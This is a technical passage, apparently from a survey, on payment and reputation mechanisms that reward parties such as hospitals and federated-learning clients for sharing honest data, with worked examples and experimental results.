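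Dividing every semivalue by the largest one also keeps payments within a budget. The top party then receives $B$ and the others receive proportionally less. This breaks the proof, because a party's report now affects both the numerator and the denominator, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Sim and colleagues could prove only that honesty maximises the expected semivalue divided by the expected maximum (plus a constant that keeps the denominator positive), which is not what the party receives. Also, if East is sure to come first, it can hold back some of its records and still collect the full $B$.

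The safe option is to fix the scaling factor before any data arrive, for instance by basing it on past projects. If the factor is too low, the payments may exceed the budget, and if it is too high, participants earn very little for honesty.

### Doing without a test set

A mediator with no data of its own can take a test set from the parties' reports. Sim and colleagues split each party's dataset at random into a training part and a test slice $T_j$. They compute semivalues against each slice in turn, and pay each party the sum over everyone else's slices:

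$$r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_i^{(T_j)}.$$

A party must not earn money from its own slice, because it could raise its payment by reporting records that predict each other. Suppose a hospital has two blood pressure readings, 120 and 140, and knows the mediator will train on one and test on the other. If it reports 130 for both, they match perfectly. When Sim and colleagues included each party's own slice in an experiment with the Friedman data, injecting synthetic records raised the cheating party's reward.

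Leaving out the party's own slice weakens the symmetry condition. North's reward depends on South's and East's slices, while South's depends on North's and East's. Two hospitals that contribute equally to every group can therefore receive different payments because of which records are in which slice. The other three conditions still hold, with "adds to every group" measured on the other parties' slices.

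When the mediator set aside 25% of each dataset for testing, honest reporting earned the most in the three main experiments. When it set aside 50%, duplicating data earned more than honest reporting on the Friedman data. Sim and colleagues suggest that the copies made up for the half that was set aside, and they recommend setting aside only a small share. In their other tests, however, smaller test sets made the scores more variable.

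The scheme also lets a dishonest party lower its rivals' rewards. When one party injected false records, some of them landed in its test slice. The honest parties' data predicted those records badly, and the honest parties' rewards fell. A hospital might accept a lower payment to harm its competitors.

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies fairness without a test set or money. The parties want to estimate several averages, and each can collect some kinds of measurement more cheaply than others, so they trade data. They must divide the work of collecting it fairly. Total cost is lowest when the cheapest party collects most of the data, but this can leave that party worse off than if it had worked alone. Clinton and colleagues use bargaining theory to choose a more even division, and they enforce it by checking each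 submission against the others. They also prove that no non-trivial mechanism can make honest reporting a dominant strategy in this setting.

### Results with four models

Sim and colleagues tested their rule on four tasks, each with three parties.

| Task | Bayesian model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman function | Gaussian process, a flexible form of regression | 400, 300 and 300 synthetic records |
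| Heart disease | Logistic regression | 990 patients, 30% of them for testing |
| Power plant output | Neural network with one layer of 100 units | 9,568 records, 25% of them for testing |
| Type of blood cell | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained image network | 10,927 training and 3,007 test images |

One party used each of the five misreports described at the start, while the other two parties were honest. When it invented records, they amounted to 10% of its data. When it corrupted outputs, it changed 5% of the labels in the two classification tasks and added random error to the outputs in the other two tasks.

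On the first three tasks, the first party's score alone and its Shapley value, each averaged over 20 test sets, were highest when it reported honestly. When it withheld records or corrupted outputs, the other parties' Shapley values rose, as fairness requires, because their data had become more important to the pool.

Duplicating data benefited the party that did it on the blood cell images, and came close to doing so elsewhere. The next table shows the first party's average Shapley value in two larger tests.

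| First party's report | Friedman, 20 parties | Blood cells, 6 parties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest | 0.0161 | 1.160 |
| Half of the records | 0.0110 | 1.116 |
| Corrupted outputs | 0.0114 | 1.122 |
| Three copies | 0.0161 | 1.167 |
| Invented records added | −0.0058 | 1.140 |
| Blurred measurements | 0.0062 | 1.153 |

With 20 parties, copying lowered the payment by only 0.2%, far less than the variation between runs. On the blood cell data, copying raised the payment by 0.6%. Sim and colleagues write in the caption that honesty earned the highest payment, but elsewhere they acknowledge that blood cells are an exception. They explain that the prior was too vague, so the model was less confident than its accuracy justified, and copying made it more confident.

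This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over the test sets that are plausible under the agreed prior. But a hospital that suspects the prior is too vague can still cheat by copying its records, and can expect to gain from it.

### When the model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the mediator has the right model of its own test set. To test this assumption, Sim and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to the test outputs without adjusting the model to account for it. The party earned the most by reporting honestly while the error was small. With larger errors, it earned more by withholding half of its records on the Friedman data, and by corrupting its outputs on the heart disease and power plant data.

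The reason is that the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose honest data lead a model to give the correct diagnosis a probability of 95%, while corrupted data lower this to 80%. If every label in the test set is right, the honest data score −0.05 per patient and the corrupted data −0.22. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the honest data score −0.64 and the corrupted data −0.50. The two scores are equal when about 11% of the labels are wrong. A hospital that knows the mediator's labels are poor therefore has a reason to make its own data worse.

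Other errors in the model had similar effects. When Sim and colleagues generated the test set from a slightly altered Friedman function, a party still earned the most by reporting honestly, but with larger alterations it earned more by withholding or inventing records. Changing the mix of test records had less effect. Honesty remained the best choice on every task except blood cells when the test set covered a different range of inputs from the party's own data.

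Some of these errors are avoidable. The model can allow each dataset its own level of random error, so a mediator that knows how unreliable its labels are can account for that. A hospital with an imprecise blood pressure monitor can likewise declare the imprecision instead of altering its readings. In a test on the Friedman data, a party's score fell as the error level it declared moved away from the true one, so it had no reason to exaggerate its precision.

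## Payment rules that need no agreed statistical model

PMI payments work only if the mediator and every party accept the same prior and the same model of how the data arise. Three hospitals may disagree about both, and a sensible prior is hard to specify for text or photographs. Other rules compare the parties' reports directly, or use many repeated tasks to measure how closely the reports are related.

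### Comparing two sets of readings

In their 2025 work on data marketplaces, Clinton and colleagues start from the Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Write $F_X(t)$ for the share of readings in sample $X$ that are at most $t$. For samples of $n$ and $m$ readings, with $z$ running over all of them, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{CvM}(X,Y)=\frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}\sum_{z}\big(F_X(z)-F_Y(z)\big)^2.$$

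Suppose one hospital has blood pressure readings of 120 and 140, and another has 130 and 150.

| Reading | Share of first sample at or below it | Share of second sample at or below it | Squared gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.5, and the factor in front is 4/16, so the statistic is 0.125. If the second hospital had readings of 150 and 160 instead, the statistic would be 0.375.

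Paying parties for closely matching samples does not make them honest. In the earlier coin example, a party that has seen two heads expects another party's flips to come up heads 75% of the time. If the mediator penalised only the squared gap between the shares of heads in the two reports, the party would do best to invent flips until its own report had three heads for every tail.

Clinton and colleagues remove this temptation by having the mediator make the forecast. For each party, the mediator

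1. draws one record $T$ at random from the other parties' data and calls the rest $Z$,
2. uses the party's report $Y_i$ and the record $T$ to forecast the share of $Z$ that is at most $T$, and
3. charges the party the squared error of that forecast:

$$L_i=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[F_Z(T)\mid X_i=Y_i,\,T\big]-F_Z(T)\Big)^2.$$

The conditional average is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. If the other parties are honest, a false report can only make the forecast worse on average.

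The next table applies the rule to party A, which has seen two heads, when B and C have one flip each. Tails count as 0 and heads as 1. If $T$ is heads, the remaining flip must be at most $T$, so the loss is zero. If $T$ is tails, the mediator must forecast whether the remaining flip is also tails. The payment is $100 × (1 − loss).

| A's report | Forecast of tails when $T$ is tails | Expected loss | Expected payment |
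|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two heads (honest) | 40% | 0.0600 | $94.00 |
| One head (one withheld) | 50% | 0.0625 | $93.75 |
| Four heads (duplicated) | 29% | 0.0633 | $93.67 |
| Nothing | 67% | 0.0778 | $92.22 |
| Two tails (altered) | 80% | 0.1000 | $90.00 |

The loss always lies between 0 and 1, so the mediator doesn't have to search for limits on the score, as it does under the PMI rule of Chen, Shen and Zheng. An extra honest record strictly lowers the expected loss, unless the prior is so rigid that more data cannot change the forecast. But the forecast in step 2 still requires a prior.

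### Dropping the prior

The second version of the rule replaces the Bayesian forecast with a simple count. The mediator splits the other parties' data into a single record $T$, a supplement $W$ and a comparison set $Z$. It adds $W$ to the party's report and computes

$$L_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(F_{(Y_i,W)}^{k}(T)-F_{Z}^{k}(T)\Big)^2.$$

The index $k$ runs over $K$ *features*, which are numbers that the mediator calculates from each record. A feature might be age or blood pressure for patients, while a neural network produces the features for text and images.

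Honesty is now only an approximate equilibrium. For features that vary continuously, Clinton and colleagues prove that no misreport lowers a party's expected loss by more than

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{6\,(|X_i|+|W|)}.$$

Suppose a hospital has 300 readings, its partners hold 400, and the mediator uses 50 of those 400 for $W$ and 349 for $Z$. If the maximum payment is $100, the hospital earns $99.90 on average by reporting honestly, and no lie can earn it more than 5 cents extra. It would earn $99.62 by submitting nothing, so submitting its 300 real readings earns it 28 cents more.

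The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because $\varepsilon$ is as large as the part of the expected loss that the hospital's report can influence. The hospital can get some of that gain by inventing data. Suppose $W$ is empty and the hospital knows that readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. It can fit a normal curve to its 300 readings and submit thousands of invented readings that follow the curve. The curve estimates the true distribution more accurately than the raw readings do, so this part of the loss falls by about 45%, which is worth 2.5 cents out of $100. Submitting every record twice costs the hospital nothing when $W$ is empty, because the shares stay the same.

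The rule also checks each feature separately. Suppose a hospital shuffles its diagnoses among its patients. The distribution of blood pressure and the share of patients who are sick both stay the same. If those are the only features, the hospital's loss doesn't change, even though its data are now useless for predicting disease. To detect this, the mediator would need a feature that combines the two, such as one that equals a patient's blood pressure if the patient is sick and zero otherwise. Clinton and colleagues acknowledge that no way of choosing features is best in every case.

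### Buying data, paying for collection and sharing without money

Clinton and colleagues apply the Bayesian version of their rule to three problems. In the simplest, a mediator with budget $B$ buys data that $m$ parties already hold, and pays party $i$ the amount $\frac{B}{m}(1-L_i)$. Payments are never negative and never exceed the budget.

In the second problem, the parties still have to collect the data, at a cost of $c$ per record. The buyer works out the total number of records $n^*$ that maximises its value $v(n)$ minus the cost $cn$, and asks each party for an equal share. The payment is

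$$\pi_i=\frac{v(n^*)}{m}\,(1-\alpha L_i),$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the last record a party collects raises its expected payment by exactly $c$. The proof requires $\alpha\le1$ and diminishing returns to extra records.

These conditions are demanding. Suppose a buyer wants three hospitals to take 200 blood pressure readings each, and each reading costs the hospital $5. Clinton and colleagues' bounds on the loss imply that the 201st reading can lower a hospital's expected loss by at most 1/60,000. The buyer would therefore have to value the data at $300,000 or more per hospital, although each hospital's readings cost only $1,000. It would also pay out nearly all of that value, keeping only a share equal to an honest hospital's expected loss, which is at most 0.13%.

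The third problem is sharing without money, where the mediator rewards a low loss with more of the other parties' records. It sets the scale so that an honest party's expected reward is halfway between the value of its own data and the value of everyone else's. If value is proportional to the number of records, a hospital with 200 records whose partners hold 500 would receive 350 on average. But the formula gives a negative number of records whenever the hospital's loss is more than 3.3 times the expected loss. If the mediator hands over nothing in those cases, it limits the reward to a minimum of zero, and the proof of truthfulness no longer holds.

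### Tests with generated text and images

In simulations with coin-like data, Clinton and colleagues compared the Bayesian rule with three standard statistics: the plain Cramér–von Mises test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which uses the largest gap between the two curves), and the difference in means. Inventing data always raised the loss under the Bayesian rule, but under each standard statistic, at least one of the two kinds of invention they tried lowered it.

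Experiments tested the version without a prior on questions about Wikipedia articles and on photographs of flowers. The dishonest party used a small language model or image generator to double its dataset.

| Data | Real records held | Loss if honest | Loss with invented records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions | 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| Questions | 2,500 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Flowers | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

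The three standard statistics detected these inventions too, so the experiment does not show that the new rule is better. The penalties are also small. With a maximum payment of $100, inventing 2,500 questions would cost the party about 5 cents.

### When the parties' data really differ

Clinton and colleagues assume that all records come from the same distribution. If they do not, the rule penalises honest parties. Suppose readings average 130 among the partners' patients, but the hospital with 300 patients treats an older population whose readings average 140. The standard deviation is 20 in both groups. Under the version without a prior, with the same $W$ and $Z$ as before, the honest hospital earns about $98.30. It could earn $99.62 by submitting nothing, and even more by discarding readings until its data resembled the partners'. The rule therefore discourages the hospital from sharing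 data on older patients, which the joint model may lack.

A Bayesian model can in principle avoid this by including a separate parameter for each hospital's population, but the parties then have to agree on a more complicated model.

### Returning noisier data for a suspicious report

Earlier work on estimating a single average also compared a party's report with everyone else's data. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies parties that measure the same normally distributed quantity and share data without payments. Each party wants to minimise its squared error plus its collection costs, and none has a prior.

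Suppose 16 hospitals want to estimate mean blood pressure, individual readings have a standard deviation of 20, and each hospital considers the burden of taking one reading equal to 0.01 units of squared error. A hospital working alone would take 200 readings, giving a squared error of 2 and a burden of 2, for a total of 4. If the hospitals pooled their readings, each would need to take only 50, and its total would fall to 1. But a hospital that took none would have a total of only 0.53, because the other 750 readings estimate the mean nearly as well as 800. Requiring 50 readings from every hospital does not help if a hospital can invent them and leave them out of its own estimate.

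Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy's mechanism gives each hospital 50 of the other hospitals' readings unaltered, as a set $Z_i$. It adds random noise to the remaining 700, with variance

$$\eta_i^2=\alpha^2\big(\bar Y_i-\bar Z_i\big)^2.$$

Here $\bar Y_i$ is the average of the hospital's report and $\bar Z_i$ the average of the unaltered set. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the number of parties, the spread of the readings and the cost of collection, and is about 9.3 in this example. Two honest averages of 50 readings typically differ by about 4, which makes the noisy readings worth the same as 156 clean ones. If a hospital invents readings whose average is off by 20, the noisy readings are worth the same as 8 clean ones.

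A hospital could measure five patients and generate 45 more readings from those five. The average of all 50 readings would be no more accurate than an average of five, so the hospital would tend to receive noisier data.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that collecting the recommended number of readings and submitting them unaltered is an equilibrium, and that every party does better than it would alone. The sum of all parties' errors and costs is at most twice the lowest possible. In this example each hospital's total is 1.78, because even honest hospitals receive some noise.

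The equilibrium is not unique, because all the hospitals could add the same constant to their readings and subtract it from their final estimates without making anyone worse off. The guarantee also depends on each hospital weighting clean and noisy readings in the best way. If the mechanism were designed for a cruder estimate, a hospital could collect less data and make up for it with better statistical methods. For other distributions with a limited spread, the equilibrium is only approximate, but it becomes more exact as the number of parties grows.

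### Penalties on model updates

In federated learning the mediator sees numbers computed from the data, so it can compare only those. Dorner and colleagues, who studied parties that gain from their competitors' errors, propose penalising each party for the distance between its message $m_i$ and the average message $\bar m$, then sharing the proceeds among the others:

$$p_i=C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2.$$

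In the earlier example, three hospitals had averages of 130, 132 and 134. With $C=0.5$ and honest reports, the first and third hospitals pay 1 each and the second receives 2. If the first hospital reports 160 instead, it pays 121 while the second receives 47 and the third receives 74. If the true average is 132, the lie raises the rivals' squared error from 0 to 100, which the first hospital values at 100, but its payment rises by 120.

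The size of $C$ follows from a short calculation. Random noise with variance $\alpha^2$ in one party's message adds $\alpha^2/N^2$ to its rivals' squared error. It adds $C\alpha^2\big((N-1)^2-1\big)/N^2$ to the party's net penalty. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if

$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1},$$

or 1/3 for three parties and 1/80 for ten. With two parties the penalties cancel and deter nothing. Honest parties expect to pay zero on average, but this calculation requires every party to value money and accuracy on the same scale.

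Where money is not an option, the server can send noisier results to parties whose messages look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues originally claimed that this worked without further conditions. They later found a mistake while using a language model to translate their proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A party that ignores the server's answer and relies on its own data is unaffected by the noise, so it can ruin everyone else's estimate without making its own worse. The corrected theorem limits how much weight a party may put on its own data. With three parties that care equally about their own accuracy and their rivals' errors, and $C=1$, the limit is 65%.

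For training over $T$ rounds, the server applies the same penalty in each round, with weight $C_t$. If the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), the noise a rational party adds is at most

$$\alpha_t\le\frac{8\,L\,L_U\,N}{C_t\,(N-2)\,\mu\,\sqrt{T+\eta}}.$$

$L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, $L_U$ limits how strongly a party's reward responds to the loss, $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $\eta$ is a constant from the learning-rate schedule. Doubling the penalty halves the bound. The theorem covers only zero-mean random noise that the party plans in advance, not attempts to push the model in a particular direction.

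Dorner and colleagues tested the penalty on FeMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,597 writers as the parties. A third of the writers could add noise, and each was rewarded for making the final model worse. Without penalties, heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. Adding noise no longer benefited writers once the penalty weight $C$ reached 0.00005. Even at four times that weight, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean did not remove the incentive to add noise, because writers could do as much damage by adding more of it.

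### Clients who want different models

A writer with unusual handwriting pays more under this rule despite doing nothing wrong. Dorner and colleagues warn that people who expect this may choose not to take part, and advise using the penalties only among firms.

Differences in data also create a motive for lying that has nothing to do with rivalry. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, study clients who care only about their own accuracy. They give an example with four clients whose losses depend on a single parameter $x$:

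$$x^2,\quad (x-1)^2+1,\quad 3(x-2)^2+2,\quad (x-0.5)^2+3.$$

The average loss is lowest at $x=1.25$. If the first client triples every gradient it sends, training ends at $x=0.94$ instead. This lowers the first client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 but raises the third client's from 3.69 to 5.39 and the average from 2.47 to 2.62. When many clients can scale their updates like this, most have a reason to exaggerate, and all end up with larger errors.

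The payment rule that Chakarov and colleagues propose is for FedSGD, the form of federated learning in which clients send a gradient in every round. In the basic model, client $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$ and sends $a\,g_i+b\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise, $b\ge 0$ and $a$ is at least 1 in absolute value. Two numbers limit how different the clients can be. The first, $\zeta$, concerns the lengths of their expected gradients:

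$$\Big|\,\lVert\nabla F_i(\theta)\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla F(\theta)\rVert^2\,\Big|\le\zeta^2.$$

$F_i$ is client $i$'s expected loss, and $F$ is the average over all clients. The constant $\rho$ limits how much the variance of the gradients can differ between clients. The condition on $\zeta$ allows two clients' gradients to point in opposite directions, as long as they are about the same size.

Chakarov and colleagues prove that if the other clients are honest, an honest client's expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could achieve:

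$$\mathbb{E}[U_i(\text{honest})]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_i(\text{any strategy})]-\varepsilon.$$

The client's best strategy is also within $\varepsilon$ of honesty, which matters because a client might otherwise distort its gradients heavily for a tiny gain. The server makes neither a profit nor a loss, and each client's total payment has an upper bound. For strongly convex losses, training converges at the usual rate. In experiments on handwriting, tweet sentiment and predicting the next character in Shakespeare, the payments removed the incentive to manipulate gradients, including when the server used medians or clients trained for several steps between messages.

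### Measuring agreement over many tasks

In *multi-task peer prediction*, two parties repeat the same kind of task many times, so the mediator can learn how closely their answers are related without needing a prior. Suppose two cardiologists each label the same heart tracings as normal or abnormal. Both say "normal" 40% of the time, both say "abnormal" 40% of the time, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs 10% of the time. These four probabilities form a matrix $F$, which the mediator does not know.

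The mediator wants to pay according to a mutual information, and Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, use the term broadly. It can be any function of $F$ that is zero when the answers are independent and obeys the data-processing inequality for both parties. One such function is the *determinant mutual information*,

$$G(F)=16\det(F)^2.$$

For the two cardiologists, the determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, and $G$ is 0.36. $G$ falls to 0.09 if one of them flips a random quarter of the labels, and to zero if one always answers "normal".

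To pay this amount, the mediator needs an *unbiased estimator*, a formula that turns observed answers into payments whose average equals $G(F)$ for every $F$. The expected payment then satisfies the data-processing inequality, so no party can gain by distorting its answers. If the estimator were biased, a party might gain by increasing the bias. For four tracings, the best unbiased estimator is a short table.

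| Labels on four tracings | Payment |
|---|---:|
| Agree on all four, two normal and two abnormal | 8/3 |
| Disagree on all four, two in each direction | 8/3 |
| Each of the four combinations once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The two cardiologists receive 8/3 with probability 15.4% and −4/3 with probability 3.8%, for an average payment of 0.36. The other 81% of the time they receive nothing, including when they agree that all four tracings are normal. Using more tracings reduces this randomness.

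The determinant rule is *dominantly truthful*, meaning honesty is a dominant strategy. However, a cardiologist who always swaps the two labels earns as much as an honest one, because swapping only flips the determinant's sign and the rule squares the determinant. The theory also assumes that each party treats every task the same way, although Aznag and colleagues cite a recent proof that honesty remains optimal under this rule without that assumption.

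### How many tasks the mediator needs

Aznag and colleagues prove that no useful rule of this kind works with three tasks or fewer. The average of any payment based on $k$ tasks is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the entries of $F$. With two possible answers, a polynomial that is zero for independent answers must contain $\det(F)$ as a factor. Since a mutual information is never negative, the polynomial must contain $\det(F)^2$, which already has degree four. With four or five tasks, the determinant rule is the only option apart from rescaling, and with six there are others. The ordinary mutual information that underlies PMI payments contains logarithms, so it has no unbiased estimator for any fixed number of tasks.

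Aznag and colleagues report a follow-up result by Yuqing Kong that $n$ possible answers require at least $2n$ tasks. If the two parties have different numbers of possible answers, no fixed number of tasks is enough.

If the number of tasks can vary, a mediator needs only three on average. It uses a quadratic score to pay one party for how well its answers help to predict the other's. If the first two pairs of answers match, the mediator keeps assigning tasks until the paid party repeats its first answer. The payment grows with the number of extra tasks, so the paid party can raise it by avoiding that answer for as long as it is willing to keep working. Another version prevents this but needs $n+1$ tasks on average.

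A pool of hospital records rarely contains even four suitable tasks. If each hospital's whole dataset counts as one answer, the pool is a single task. Reducing 200 yes-or-no diagnoses to a count of sick patients still leaves 201 possible answers, which would require 402 separate pools, each with its own disease rate. No fixed number of pools would be enough if one hospital has 200 patients and another has 300.

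Counting each patient as a task does not work either, unless both hospitals examined the same patients. Two different patients at two hospitals are related only through the disease rate, which is the same for every pair in the pool. Given that rate, one patient's diagnosis provides no information about the other's, so the determinant is zero and honest hospitals earn nothing on average. The method suits parties that label the same images or documents. A mediator that works with the same hospitals for several rounds can instead keep a reputation for each of them.

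## Reputation built up over repeated rounds

A mediator that works with the same parties repeatedly can make a party's report in one round affect its income in later rounds. It keeps a *reputation* for each party, a number that it updates after every round, whereas the scores described so far settle the payment for only one dataset. The mediator can use the reputation to set the party's pay, to weight its data in the model, or to decide whether to admit it at all.

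Many reputation rules are versions of a moving average:

$$r_{t+1}=\alpha\,r_t+(1-\alpha)\,s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of the report in round $t$, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the mediator discounts older scores. The score may come from a test set, from agreement with the other parties, or from ratings by other mediators, and the reputation can't be more reliable than that source.

Suppose a hospital starts with a reputation of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the mediator pays $100 times the reputation at the start of each round. Honest reports score 0.9 and false ones 0.1. The hospital is honest twice and then lies.

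| Round | Reputation at start | Pay | Score of report | New reputation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | $50 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | $70 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | $80 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The hospital earns the most in the round when it lies. The loss starts in round 4, when it earns $45 instead of $85. If it is honest from then on, the shortfall halves every round, from $40 to $20 to $10, and adds up to $80. A different $\alpha$ would spread the $80 over more or fewer rounds but would not change the total. Under this rule, a lie that brings in more than $80 is profitable however long the collaboration lasts. To deter more profitable lies, the mediator must be able to expel the party.

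### Limiting a party's influence until it has earned trust

A mediator can also limit the damage a liar does, whatever the liar's motives. Resnick and Sami designed the *influence limiter* in 2007 for websites that recommend films or books, where sellers post false ratings to promote their products. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises how it works. When a user later rates a recommended item, the website measures how much each earlier rating improved or worsened its prediction. It then limits each rater's influence on the next item, so that the rater can do no more harm than the total good they have done so far plus a small allowance $c/n$.

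An attacker with $n$ identities can therefore do at most $c$ in net damage, even if most raters are dishonest. However, the website also ignores some good ratings from newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$, and that no equally robust system can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Until they have rated many items, an informed newcomer and one who guesses at random are hard to tell apart.

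Radanovic and Faltings (2016), in *Limiting the Influence of Low Quality Information in Community Sensing*, adapted the idea to air-pollution maps that combine readings from privately owned sensors. The original limiter blends every report into the prediction according to its weight. With a pollution model that the mediator can only run and not take apart, this needs on the order of $2^n$ runs per round for $n$ reports, or about a trillion for 40 sensors. Radanovic and Faltings use a lottery instead. The mediator accepts a report with probability $\rho_t/(1+\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the sensor's reputation. When a trusted sensor later supplies an accurate reading, the mediator gives the report a score $s_t$ between −1 and 1 for how much it would have improved the map, and updates the reputation:

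$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t\left(1+\tfrac12 s_t\right)$$

The report's expected effect on the map is $\Delta_t=\frac{\rho_t}{1+\rho_t}s_t$. Substituting this into the update gives $1+\rho_{t+1}=(1+\rho_t)(1+\frac12\Delta_t)$. Taking logarithms, adding up all $T$ rounds and using $\ln(1+x)\le x$ leads to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\;\ge\;2\ln\frac{1+\rho_{T+1}}{1+\rho_0}\;>\;-2\ln(1+\rho_0)\;\ge\;-2\rho_0.$$

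A party that starts with a reputation of $\rho_0=0.1$ can therefore never do more than 0.2 units of net damage. If it submits three useful reports that each score 0.5, its reputation rises to 0.195 and its total expected contribution reaches 0.169 units. A harmful report that scores −1 then does 0.163 units of expected damage, which cancels almost all of that contribution.

The theorem limits the mediator's total loss, but lying can still benefit someone who cares about only a single day. Radanovic and Faltings mention a factory owner who installs sensors to hide the factory's pollution. Such an owner could report accurately for months and lie when an inspector is due. Radanovic and Faltings point out that the report with the highest expected score is the most useful one, which may not be the true measurement if other sensors are lying or the pollution model is imperfect. The bound also covers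 only a report's immediate effect, not any harm it does by distorting how the model uses later reports. Resnick and Sami acknowledge the same gap in the original limiter.

The bound is still much stronger than any guarantee possible with a fixed threshold. Suppose the mediator accepts reports only from sensors with a reputation above 0.5. A sensor can then send accurate readings while its reputation is below 0.5 and false ones while it is above, so the mediator uses only the false ones. Radanovic and Faltings prove that the damage from this strategy can grow without limit.

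They simulated 40 private sensors, 30 of them malicious, using modelled nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 places in Strasbourg. They compared the influence limits with a standard reputation system, which divides each sensor's positive contributions by the total size of its contributions and uses a threshold of 0.5. The standard system coped with sensors that were honest for 1,000 hours and then always reported low pollution, but not with three subtler strategies, such as lying only while trusted. Under two of those three, its average loss kept growing. With the influence limits, the average loss over a long period was close to zero under all four strategies.

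### The price of caution

Starting everyone with a low reputation means ignoring honest newcomers. In the Strasbourg example, Radanovic and Faltings calculate that the 30 malicious sensors can do at most 6 units of damage, and that at most 104 units of information are lost from the 10 honest ones. They estimate that an honest sensor's reputation grew by about 0.1% per hour. At that rate, it takes about 2,300 hours to rise from 0.1 to 1, the point at which the mediator uses half of the sensor's reports.

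A hospital's yearly dataset would probably improve a model more than one pollution reading improves a map. But a hospital that earned the highest possible score every time would still need six rounds to reach a reputation of 1. If the pool collects data once a year, the mediator would discard most of what an excellent hospital sent in the first five years.

A higher starting reputation shortens the wait but allows more damage. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the bound on damage to a tenth but roughly doubles the main part of the bound on lost information. Reputation therefore suits sensors and phones, which report constantly, much better than a few hospitals that pool their records once.

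### Scoring model updates in federated learning

Federated training has many rounds, but the mediator sees only model updates and often has no trusted data to check them against. Most reputation schemes for federated learning therefore judge an update by whether it looks normal.

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, count each party's good and bad rounds. If $a$ rounds were good and $b$ were bad, the reputation is

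$$T=(1-u)\frac{a}{a+b}+\gamma u,$$

where $u$ is the probability that a message gets lost and $\gamma$ is the credit the mediator gives for this uncertainty. With 20 good rounds, 5 bad ones, $u=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the reputation is 0.77. The full version gives recent rounds more weight and adds the opinions of other mediators who have worked with the party.

The mediator classifies a round by checking whether the party's computing time fits the amount of data it was supposed to use, and by testing for poisoned updates. Kang and colleagues assume that the parties' data are similar enough for that test to work. They store the ratings on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter later, but a mediator can still enter a false rating.

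The same group's *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses contract theory to set pay. As the survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021) explains, the mediator offers a list of contracts, designed so that nobody loses by taking part and everybody prefers the contract meant for them. For example, it could offer $20 for 10 hours of training and $41 for 30 hours. A party whose costs are $1 an hour makes $10 on the short contract and $11 on the long one, so it chooses the long one. A party whose costs are $2 an hour breaks even on the short contract and would lose $19 on the long one. The survey also describes a combined scheme, in which reputation identifies reliable devices and contracts attract those with good data. Like the auctions described earlier, the contracts deal with hidden costs, so all the protection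 against false data has to come from reputation.

Kang and colleagues tested the reputation part of their scheme on handwritten digits. One simulated party behaved well for six tasks and then sent bad updates with 80% probability. Its reputation fell soon after the change, and faster at first than under two simpler formulas. The test shows that the score responds to misbehaviour that the mediator has detected. They did not compare the party's earnings with what it would have earned by staying honest.

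*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) computes reputations from the parties' updates, without test data or outside ratings. The server combines all updates into one, weighted by reputation, and scores each party by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined one. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each party's reputation is a moving average of its scores, with $\alpha=0.95$. Parties with higher reputations receive more complete versions of the combined update, and the server permanently removes any party whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share.

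The table shows test accuracy on handwritten digits with 10 honest parties. Figures for relabelling are the best accuracy any party reached, and those for the other attacks are ranges across honest parties. Multi-Krum is a filter that discards the updates furthest from the rest and keeps no record of earlier rounds.

| Attack | Attackers | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Reputation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
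| Multiply updates by −100 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 92–94% |
| Invert each value | 2 | 9% | 17% | 92–94% |
| Relabel "1" as "7" | 2 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Relabel "1" as "7" | 11 | 90.9% | 96.3% | 93.5% |

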